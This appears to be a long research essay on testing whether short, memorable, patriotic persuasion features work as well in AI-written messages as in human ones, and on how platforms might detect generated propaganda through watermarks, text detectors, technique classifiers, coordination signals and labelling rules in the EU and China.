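A common mistake is to test the effect of brevity separately in human and model text. Suppose 600 people read each of the four kinds of message, and brevity adds 2 points to human text (*p* = 0.02) and 1.4 points to model text (*p* = 0.11). These results don't show that brevity works only in human text. The effects differ by 0.6 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time if brevity helped both equally. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies of interactions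 appear to have worked.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature transfers because a study found no significant difference. With only 50 people per group, a study would find no significant difference more than nine times out of ten, even if the feature added 2 points to human text and nothing to model text. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

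An equivalence test avoids this problem. The researchers set bounds, such as −1 and +1 points, and run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −1 or lower and the other to rule out +1 or higher. If both succeed, they can treat the difference as small enough to ignore. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds. The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% at each end, matching the 5% level of each test.

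The researchers have to decide how large a difference matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better" when their rating falls by about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Political persuasion has no such standard. If the researchers expect a feature to add 2 points to the effect of human text, bounds of ±1 would require it to add more than half as much to the effect of a model's text.

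When there is no other basis for choosing a bound, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough participants to detect. For a small transfer study, that would be too wide. With 100 people in each of two groups, his method gives bounds of ±0.41 standard deviations, or about 6 points if the standard deviation is 15, so a feature could lose its entire 2-point effect and the loss would still fall within the bounds.

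The difference between the AI and human effects is a better measure of transfer than their ratio, which becomes meaningless when the human effect is near zero. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the remaining effects were 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for human persuaders, a ratio of nearly five. But the true human effect could have been slightly above or below zero, and changing it from 0.1 to −0.1 would change the ratio from 19 to −19. The difference was much more stable, at 1.5 points with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2.4.

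### How many people and messages the study needs

The number of people needed depends on how much their ratings vary for reasons other than the message. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and ratings before and after the message correlate at 0.8. Adjusting for the earlier rating leaves a residual standard deviation, σ, of 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points.

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% significance level, meaning that the study would detect a real effect four times out of five. To detect an effect of δ points in one author's text, each group needs

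*n* = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

With σ at 15 and δ at 2, the formula gives about 880 people reading text with the feature and 880 reading text without it. An interaction compares four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. If the effect halves from 2 points in human text to 1 point in model text, the interaction is 1 point, and detecting it needs about 7,060 people in each of four groups.

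| Question | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature add 2 points in one author's text? | 880 | 1,770 |
| Does a 2-point effect disappear in model text? | 1,770 | 7,060 |
| Does a 2-point effect halve in model text? | 7,060 | 28,250 |
| Is the difference within ±1 point, if it is really zero? | 7,710 | 30,800 |

Detecting that the effect halves takes 16 times as many people as detecting the effect itself, as the 2023 blog post explains. With the same total number of people, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

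If the researchers recruited only the 1,770 people needed for the simple effect and divided them among four groups, they would have about a 10% chance of detecting the halving. When they did detect it, they would overestimate it. Applied to this example, the blog post's simulation implies an average estimate of about 3.4 points for a true difference of 1 point.

The last row of the table uses Lakens's formula, adapted for four groups. It replaces 1.96 + 0.84 with 1.64 + 1.28 because both one-sided tests have to succeed. With 7,710 people per group, the 90% interval extends about 0.56 points on either side of the estimate, so the observed difference would have to be smaller than about 0.44 points to count as transfer.

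About 30,800 people can test all three features, or about 1,930 per version. Using 16 versions doesn't require four times as many people, because half of all participants read short messages and half read long ones, whatever the wording or framing. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 people for their 2025 experiments, so a sample of this size is feasible. Testing whether transfer depends on the number of exposures could only be exploratory, because detecting a 1-point change in the interaction would take about 113,000 people, even with only two levels of exposure.

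A residual standard deviation of 15 may also be too low. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 1,396 conversations with restricted AI to 1,081 with coached debaters, and their margin of error was about 1.65 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 21, which would nearly double every number in the table.

The memory study needs far fewer people, because each person sees many messages, but it needs hundreds of messages. The recognition scores of Hodges and colleagues' 820 slogans had a standard deviation of 13 points. If new slogans vary as much, detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 217 slogans in each of four groups, or about 870 in total. Writing the versions in matched sets should reduce the number of slogans needed. In the original study, about 35 people rated each slogan and each person saw 50. At those rates, 870 slogans would require about 610 people, or 2,400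 if each of the four tests used a quarter of every person's slogans.

Recruiting more readers can't make up for having too few messages. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that in studies where the same people respond to a sample of items, power levels off below 100% however many people take part. Attitude studies face the same limit. Suppose the true effects of messages within a version have a standard deviation of 1 point. With five messages per version, the power of the 28,250-person study would fall from 80% to about 42%, and unlimited participants would raise it only to 61%. With 40 messages per version, the 28,250-person study would have about 73% power. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* notes that small effects may require more than 100 items and that showing them all to everyone would tire people, which is a good reason to give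 each person a random subset.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the general preference for large samples of items. He argues that five to ten carefully chosen items can be more than enough, and that consistency across items matters more than the average effect. He re-examined a study of when people think it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret and found that nearly half of its 20 pairs of stories did not show the reported effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where readers may have wanted to get the person help instead of punishing him.

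A few well-chosen slogans could show that a feature can work for a particular reason, but testing for transfer requires a broad sample of what people and models write, because transfer is a claim about their writing in general. The researchers should still follow Simonsohn's advice to plot the result for every message. If the benefit of patriotic framing came entirely from three slogans that mentioned a war, the average would be misleading.

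### What the possible results would show

The examples in the next table assume bounds of ±1 point. The intervals are for the effect in model text minus the effect in human text, and all but the last assume 7,710 people per group.

| Effect in human text | Effect in model text | 90% interval for the difference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 to 0.4 | The feature transfers |
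| 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | It works for models, but less well |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | −2.5 to −1.3 | It does not transfer |
| 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 to 2.4 | It helps model text more than human text |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.6 | It helps neither, so there is no benefit to transfer |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.5 | It helps only model text |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | −2.9 to 1.7 (about 1,800 people in total) | The study was too small to tell |

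The last row is the most likely outcome of a study with an ordinary budget. The estimates are closer together than in the second row, but the interval includes both zero and a complete loss of the effect.

A feature could transfer in recognition after a week but not in attitudes after six months. With three features, four dates and three measures (recognition, recall and attitude), there are 36 interactions to test, or 39 with the transmission chains. About two would be significant by chance even if the author never mattered. The researchers should name their main outcomes in advance, perhaps recognition and attitude after one month, and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

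The default messages help to interpret a positive result. If distinctive wording transfers but models rarely use it unless asked, most model-written slogans will be forgettable, and the danger comes from operators who know to ask for it. If models often use a feature that has no effect in their text, counting how often it appears would give a false impression of how persuasive the models are.

### Dropout, changing models and other threats

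Dropout is a serious problem when the difference of interest is one point. About 69% of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants returned for the long follow-up. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 45,000 people to have 30,800 at the end.

Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between groups. Suppose 71% of one group returns and 70% of the others. Lee bounds show how much this difference could matter. The researchers remove the surplus from the group with the higher return rate, first taking the people with the highest ratings and then, in a second calculation, those with the lowest. Here the surplus is 1.4% of the people who returned in that group, but removing it moves their average by about half a point in either direction. Dropout during the sessions differed between groups in two of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. AI's lead remained after this check because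 it was several points wide, but a one-point interaction might not.

The exposure would remain artificial even with incidental advertisements, because the researchers pay people to take part and choose what they see. A blood service could run a more realistic test by sending registered donors randomly assigned versions of the message and counting how many people book an appointment after each version. That would measure behaviour, but only among people who already support the cause.

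Models will also have changed by the time the six-month results arrive. Kovács (2026), in *AI for slogans?*, compared slogans for sustainable brands from several AI platforms, found that the results depended on the prompt, the language and when the slogans were generated, and concluded that such results are hard to generalise. Collecting messages over several weeks and recording the exact model versions would show how much the messages vary over time. Saving every message would let later researchers test a new model's slogans alongside the old ones, though they would need new readers for both, because memory for a slogan depends on the others in the list.

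People are bad at predicting which slogans they will remember, and so are language models without special training. Asking for predictions may save the researchers months, but it would be a poor substitute for testing memory. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier study of images in which people's predictions correlated negatively with memory, so people tended to forget the pictures they thought most memorable. If readers expect to remember patriotic slogans, a study based on ratings could find that patriotic framing makes human and model text equally "memorable" even if it helps people remember neither.

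## Flagging generated messages before they circulate

A platform that wants to stop generated propaganda before it spreads could look for machine authorship (a model wrote the text), a propaganda technique (the text appeals to patriotism or stirs up fear, whoever wrote it) or coordination (accounts that seem independent are working together). A post can meet any one of these tests without the others. A charity may use a model to write an honest appeal, a politician may write her own patriotic speech, and a covert operation may pay people to write its posts.

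Brevity, memorable wording and patriotic framing are properties of the text, so they are mainly evidence of the persuasion technique a message uses. They are weak evidence of who wrote it and no evidence that accounts are coordinating.

The platform also has to decide before publication, when it has only the text and some account data, such as the account's age and earlier posts. It does not yet know who will share the post, how quickly, or which other accounts will post the same thing within the hour.

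### Why a slogan is too short for a watermark

The most direct evidence of machine authorship is a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. In the version that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a list of favoured tokens at each step. The program slightly raises the model's scores for those tokens before it picks one. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the same key can reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens fall on them. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) writes out the test, which in slightly different symbols is

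z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens (words or word pieces), *G* is the number that fall on the favoured list, and γ is the share that would fall there by chance. The numerator is the excess over chance, and dividing by the denominator expresses it in standard deviations.

A watermark of the same strength produces a lower z in a shorter text. If a quarter of tokens would be on the watermark's list by chance (γ = 0.25) and the watermark raises that share to half, an eight-token slogan has four listed tokens instead of the expected two, so z is 2 / 1.22, or about 1.6. A 200-token passage has 100 instead of the expected 50, so z is 50 / 6.12, or about 8.2.

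A score of 1.6 is nearly worthless as evidence, because about 11% of unmarked eight-token texts would have four or more hits by chance. About one in 65,000 would have eight hits, so a platform that checked a million human-written eight-token slogans would find about 15 of them. By contrast, an unmarked 200-token text would reach 100 hits less than once in a trillion tries.

A real slogan would probably be harder to detect than this example. The list of favoured tokens depends on the preceding tokens, so if someone copies a slogan out of a longer reply, the detector cannot reconstruct the lists for the slogan's first few words. The operator may also have dictated some of the wording, which leaves the model fewer choices to mark.

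In Google's SynthID-Text, the most widely used watermark, the model draws several candidate tokens and the key is used to choose among them. Detection again improves with length. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version on two open models. The detector caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) reports much better results on another open model, with 75% caught at 150 tokens and 94% at 250, and only 0.1% of unmarked text wrongly flagged. The tests used different models and kinds of text, so the results show how much detection depends on the setup. Both used passages much longer than a slogan.

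Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. According to Desyatirikov's *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in Claude models released after 2 August 2026, and by 8 November it also listed two older models as watermarked. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that detection does not work well on small samples.

A watermark match shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Text without a match may still be AI-generated, because another company's model would have a different key or no watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may appear on human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Anthropic explains that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words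 to detect, but a translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. A refugee who asks Claude to translate her own post would therefore publish marked text.

### Detectors that work without a watermark

Other detectors rely on signs of machine writing in the text itself, such as unusually low surprisal. Short texts cause much the same problem for these detectors. In an invented example, human writing averages 5 bits of surprisal per word and a model's writing averages 4, while single words vary around either average with a standard deviation of 3 bits. If the words vary independently, the average over five words has a standard error of 1.3 bits, which is larger than the 1-bit difference the detector has to detect. Over 200 words, the standard error falls to 0.2 bits, and the difference is easy to see.

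Memorable wording makes this kind of detection harder. A model's slogan looks human if it has rare words, because they raise its surprisal, and a person's slogan looks generated if its wording is plain. A person and a model could also both write "Save water for Australia", and no detector that relies on the text alone could tell which of them wrote it.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) measured how length affects the detection of AI-generated posts. They collected 73,521 human-written messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram, and had two open models write counterparts in the style of the same users. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI post gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets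 1.

| Detector | Up to 50 characters | 50–150 characters | Over 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one trained on posts like these | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Best one that needs no training | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The top row looks encouraging even for very short posts, but those detectors were trained on output from the same two models. When the researchers tested them on tweets from real AI-run accounts, the best AUC for a single tweet fell to 0.72.

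Averaging the scores of all an account's posts worked far better. With 20 posts per account, one detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 on the same real accounts. Each post provides a little evidence, and the errors partly cancel out. A platform can do this before a new message is published because it already has the account's earlier posts, unless the account is new. The result may be too optimistic, because the accounts came from a 2023 collection of bots that had exposed themselves, for instance by posting messages that revealed a model was writing. Today's bots may be harder to catch.

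For an earlier paper, *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated tweets on 11 contested subjects, including Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine. GPTZero, a commercial detector, correctly classified about 95% of a balanced set of human tweets and tweets by the standard version of GPT-4o. When the tweets came from customised versions of the same model, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. In a study with 250 participants, people were right 61% of the time with the standard model's tweets and 54% with a customised one's.

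These models are old, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to detect. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that posts from the larger of their two models were harder to recognise.

### How well classifiers find slogans and flag-waving

A platform could ignore authorship and look for propaganda techniques instead. Researchers usually score technique classifiers by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds:

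F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 score requires both high precision and high recall. A classifier that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall, but its precision, and therefore its F1, would be low if few sentences contained the technique.

The six classifiers that Jose and colleagues built, including one for flag-waving that reacts to phrases such as "our state", have an average F1 of 0.82 on annotated news sentences. The average was only 0.30 when the task was to identify the exact phrase containing a technique, not just the sentence. They give 0.62 as the best result at SemEval-2020, a competition where teams tested systems on the same news articles with a longer list of techniques. These F1 scores can't be compared directly because the tasks differ.

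All three results come from classifying news articles, which professional writers compose in full sentences. Slogans matter more in short posts. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) used 29,596 tweets about the war in Ukraine, of which 4,037 were labelled with a persuasion technique. The four most common techniques were slogans, name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear, so flag-waving was not among them. No recent benchmark appears to give the separate scores for detecting slogans and flag-waving in such posts that a platform would need.

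General-purpose language models might be able to flag these messages without special training. Antelmi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such models label too much text as propaganda and are unsuitable as reproducible detectors. Sahitaj and colleagues got more reproducible results. They had a version of Meta's Llama 3 mark techniques in 4,534 tweets about the war and repeated the exercise five times, with identical results. Even when they shuffled the examples and definitions in the prompt, the main label stayed the same across all five runs for 94% of tweets.

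The model found a technique in all but 94 of the tweets. People had already classified them all as propaganda, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a program that labelled every tweet propaganda would have scored even higher.

### Why ordinary speech has the same features

Even a classifier that identified every patriotic slogan correctly would mostly find legitimate ones. Advertisers use short, memorable phrases, parties put the flag in their campaign material, charities appeal to national pride, and football supporters do all three. One of the example messages for the experiment asks people to donate blood with a short, distinctive and patriotic slogan: "Blood spoils like milk. Keep Britain stocked".

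Better classifiers won't solve this because propaganda, as Jowett and O'Donnell define it, depends on the purpose behind a message, and two people can post the same sentence for different purposes. A voter who writes "Put our country first" is expressing an opinion, but a company that posts it from 500 invented accounts is deceiving people about how many share that opinion. Dawkins and colleagues make a similar point about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. The opinion in such posts need not be false, because the deception is about how many people hold it.

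The overlap is greatest during national holidays, elections and wars, which is also when a platform would most want to screen posts.

### How many flagged posts would be right

How useful a screen is depends on how rare its targets are. Suppose a platform receives a million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are the propaganda it wants to find. The screen catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

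- It correctly flags 0.80 × 10,000 = 8,000 posts.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500 posts.
- Its precision is 8,000 / 57,500, or about 14%.

So about six of every seven flagged posts are false positives, even though the screen classifies roughly 95% of all posts correctly. It also misses 2,000 of the posts it is meant to catch.

To reach 50% precision, the screen could wrongly flag at most 8,000 of the 990,000 innocent posts, the same number it rightly flags. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. The next table shows how other changes affect precision.

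| Targets among posts | Share of targets caught | Innocent posts wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.09% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Catching every target barely helps, because the 49,500 false alarms remain. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The last row could describe a national holiday, when ordinary people's posts resemble the targets and the screen wrongly flags three times as many of those posts.

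The same arithmetic can make a screen look better in a benchmark than in use. In the collection of war tweets that Sahitaj and colleagues used, people had classified about 15% as propaganda. A screen that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would have a precision of 74% there, compared with 14% on the platform, because propaganda makes up a smaller share of the platform's posts. A developer who reports only precision or F1 on such a collection therefore hasn't shown how the screen would perform on ordinary traffic.

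### The case for ranking posts for human review

A precision of 14% is far too low for blocking posts automatically, but the flags could still help people decide what to read first. A team with time to check 2,000 posts will find about 20 targets if it chooses at random from all posts, and about 280 if it chooses at random from the flagged ones. Starting with the highest-scoring posts should do better still, if higher-scoring posts are more likely to be targets.

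Reviewers can also consider context that a classifier misses, such as irony, a quotation or an earthquake. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that their detectors should not ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any penalty. Dawkins and colleagues regard detection as one piece of evidence in assessing a particular harm.

Reviewing flagged posts takes a lot of labour. Sahitaj and colleagues' annotators needed an average of 152 seconds to choose the main technique in a tweet. At that speed, checking all 57,500 flagged posts would take about 2,400 hours, or a week's work for 60 people. A yes-or-no decision would probably be quicker. The researchers also found that annotators worked faster and agreed more often when a language model had marked the suspicious passages first. But they may not have been more accurate, because people who see the same suggestion may all accept the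 same mistake.

How much would the three features improve the ranking? That depends on how much more common each feature is among targets than among other posts. If 30% of targets use patriotic framing but only 10% of other posts do, finding it triples the odds that a post is a target. At a base rate of 1%, the probability rises from 1% to about 3%. During an election, 30% of ordinary posts might use it too, and then it would tell reviewers nothing. Brevity is probably even less informative, since most posts on a site like X are short anyway. (These percentages are invented, because nobody appears to have measured them on a live platform.)

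A platform might also rank posts by how much harm they could do if reviewers missed them. If brevity or distinctive wording made generated messages last longer, posts with those features would deserve earlier review. But the transfer experiment has not been run, so there is little basis yet for treating these features as signs of future harm. An account's follower count is probably a better guide, because the platform knows it before publication and Tappin's work on exposure suggests that reach varies much more than persuasiveness.

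Memorability scores have the same weakness. They predict fairly well which everyday sentences people will remember, but they may not distinguish a memorable lie from a memorable joke.

### Free expression and writers who adapt

Delaying a post can do almost as much damage as removing it, because a slogan for a protest is useless once the protest is over. In the example, the screen would delay 49,500 innocent posts in every million, and even at 50% precision it would delay 8,000. People who noticed that patriotic or punchy posts took longer to appear might avoid writing them.

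The delays would not fall evenly. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors of AI text may wrongly flag some groups more than others, and that people who aren't fluent in a language have good reasons to use a model. Nemecek and colleagues note that the evidence of unfairness to non-native English writers concerns detectors that flag predictable wording. A watermark detector checks for a key instead, so it need not share that bias, though it may work better in some languages than in others.

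A screen for patriotic language would also affect some political views more than others, and the labels used to train it could add to this. Antelmi and colleagues had six language models rate how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war while playing either a left-leaning or a right-leaning user. Tweets without a persuasion technique averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for both roles. Tweets with one averaged 2.4 for the left-leaning role and 3.4 for the right-leaning role. Role-playing models are a poor substitute for real voters, but the gap suggests that the tweets with techniques also differed in their politics. A classifier trained on them could therefore mistake a political side for a technique.

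Platforms could reduce these harms by publishing error rates for different groups, limiting how long they hold a post and letting people appeal to someone who hasn't seen the score. These steps don't remove the basic objection that the platform would be delaying lawful speech because of its style.

The other objection is that a screen changes what people write. Operators who learn that it penalises a feature will use that feature less, while ordinary users will carry on as before because they don't know or care about it. If the share of targets caught fell from 80% to 40% and false alarms stayed the same, precision would fall from 14% to about 7%, so a larger share of the flagged posts would come from innocent people. A platform would therefore need to keep checking a random sample of unflagged posts to find out what the screen had started to miss, rather than rely on a single test.

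If the popular account of propaganda were right, operators who gave up short, memorable, patriotic messages to avoid the screen would at least lose whatever persistence those features provide. Nobody yet knows how much persistence that is.

### File credentials, coordination and labels

Generated files can carry more evidence of their origin than generated text. Anthropic attaches a content credential to supported image files. This is a signed note in the metadata recording that Claude made or processed the file, and it follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. Plain text has nowhere to keep such a note. If Claude produces a poster of a slogan as an image file, a platform may therefore be able to check where it came from, but it can't do so if someone types the same words into a post. The credential disappears if someone strips the metadata, and like a watermark, it shows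 the origin of a file but not the purpose of the message.

Signs of coordination come closer to what makes a covert campaign deceptive. They include groups of accounts created on the same day, accounts that post at the same times, and unrelated accounts that publish the same unusual sentence. These signs do not depend on how long a text is or who wrote it. An operator who keeps a slogan fixed so that people will remember it makes the campaign easier to trace, because an exact slogan is easier to match across accounts than a paragraph that a model has reworded for each one.

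But genuine supporters repeat slogans too, so a match has to be combined with evidence about the accounts. Dawkins and colleagues recommend using account and network data alongside the text. Trokhymovych and colleagues caution that older bot detectors, which rely heavily on such data, do poorly against accounts run by capable language models. They also caution that platforms have made the data harder for outside researchers to obtain. They found that 20 posts reveal far more than one post does, which supports judging accounts instead of single messages, although they did not test whether accounts were working together.

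The main drawback is that the first post in a campaign has no earlier post to match. A platform can compare later posts with those it has already published, so this method can limit a campaign's spread but can't prevent its start.

Labels leave the message up but tell readers that AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes readers more resistant to persuasion. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They randomly labeled each person's message as the work of an expert AI model or a human expert, or left it unlabeled.

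The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. More than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

The experiment has limits that matter for propaganda. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, notes that the data date from 2024, the messages were factual and logical, and the researchers chose less polarising issues. Older participants also reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label described the author as an expert AI model, which is more flattering than a plain "AI-generated" notice. A slogan contains no argument to judge, so readers might rely more on its source, but the experiment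 did not test this.

Other studies have found that labels have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI rather than by a person. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since people can think less of a message and still be influenced by it. On current evidence, labels are useful to people who want to know where a message came from, but they do not reliably protect against persuasion.

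### Labelling rules in the European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect. It has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories agree to put an imperceptible watermark in generated content, "with the exception of very short text". The requirement clearly covers free-form text of more than 200 tokens, and the law firm Freshfields interprets the exception as covering anything shorter. On this reading, slogans and nearly all 280-character posts are exempt.

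The exemption makes technical sense because a watermark in eight tokens would provide almost no evidence that a message was AI-generated. The code states that detection may be unreliable even somewhat above 200 tokens, and it lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts for such text. But the exemption leaves the messages people most often associate with propaganda outside the EU's main technical safeguard.

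Publishers have a separate duty to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if its purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission lists an exception for text that has gone through human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A party whose staff approve each slogan and take responsibility for it may therefore not have to label it. It is also debatable whether a bare slogan informs the public of anything, as the duty requires. A covert operation that hides its identity is unlikely to label its posts, even though omitting the label would break the rule.

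China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, place more of the work on platforms. They require visible labels on generated text and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell readers when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. A slogan pasted in as plain text has no metadata, so the platform has to rely on the user's declaration or on a detector that works poorly on such short text.
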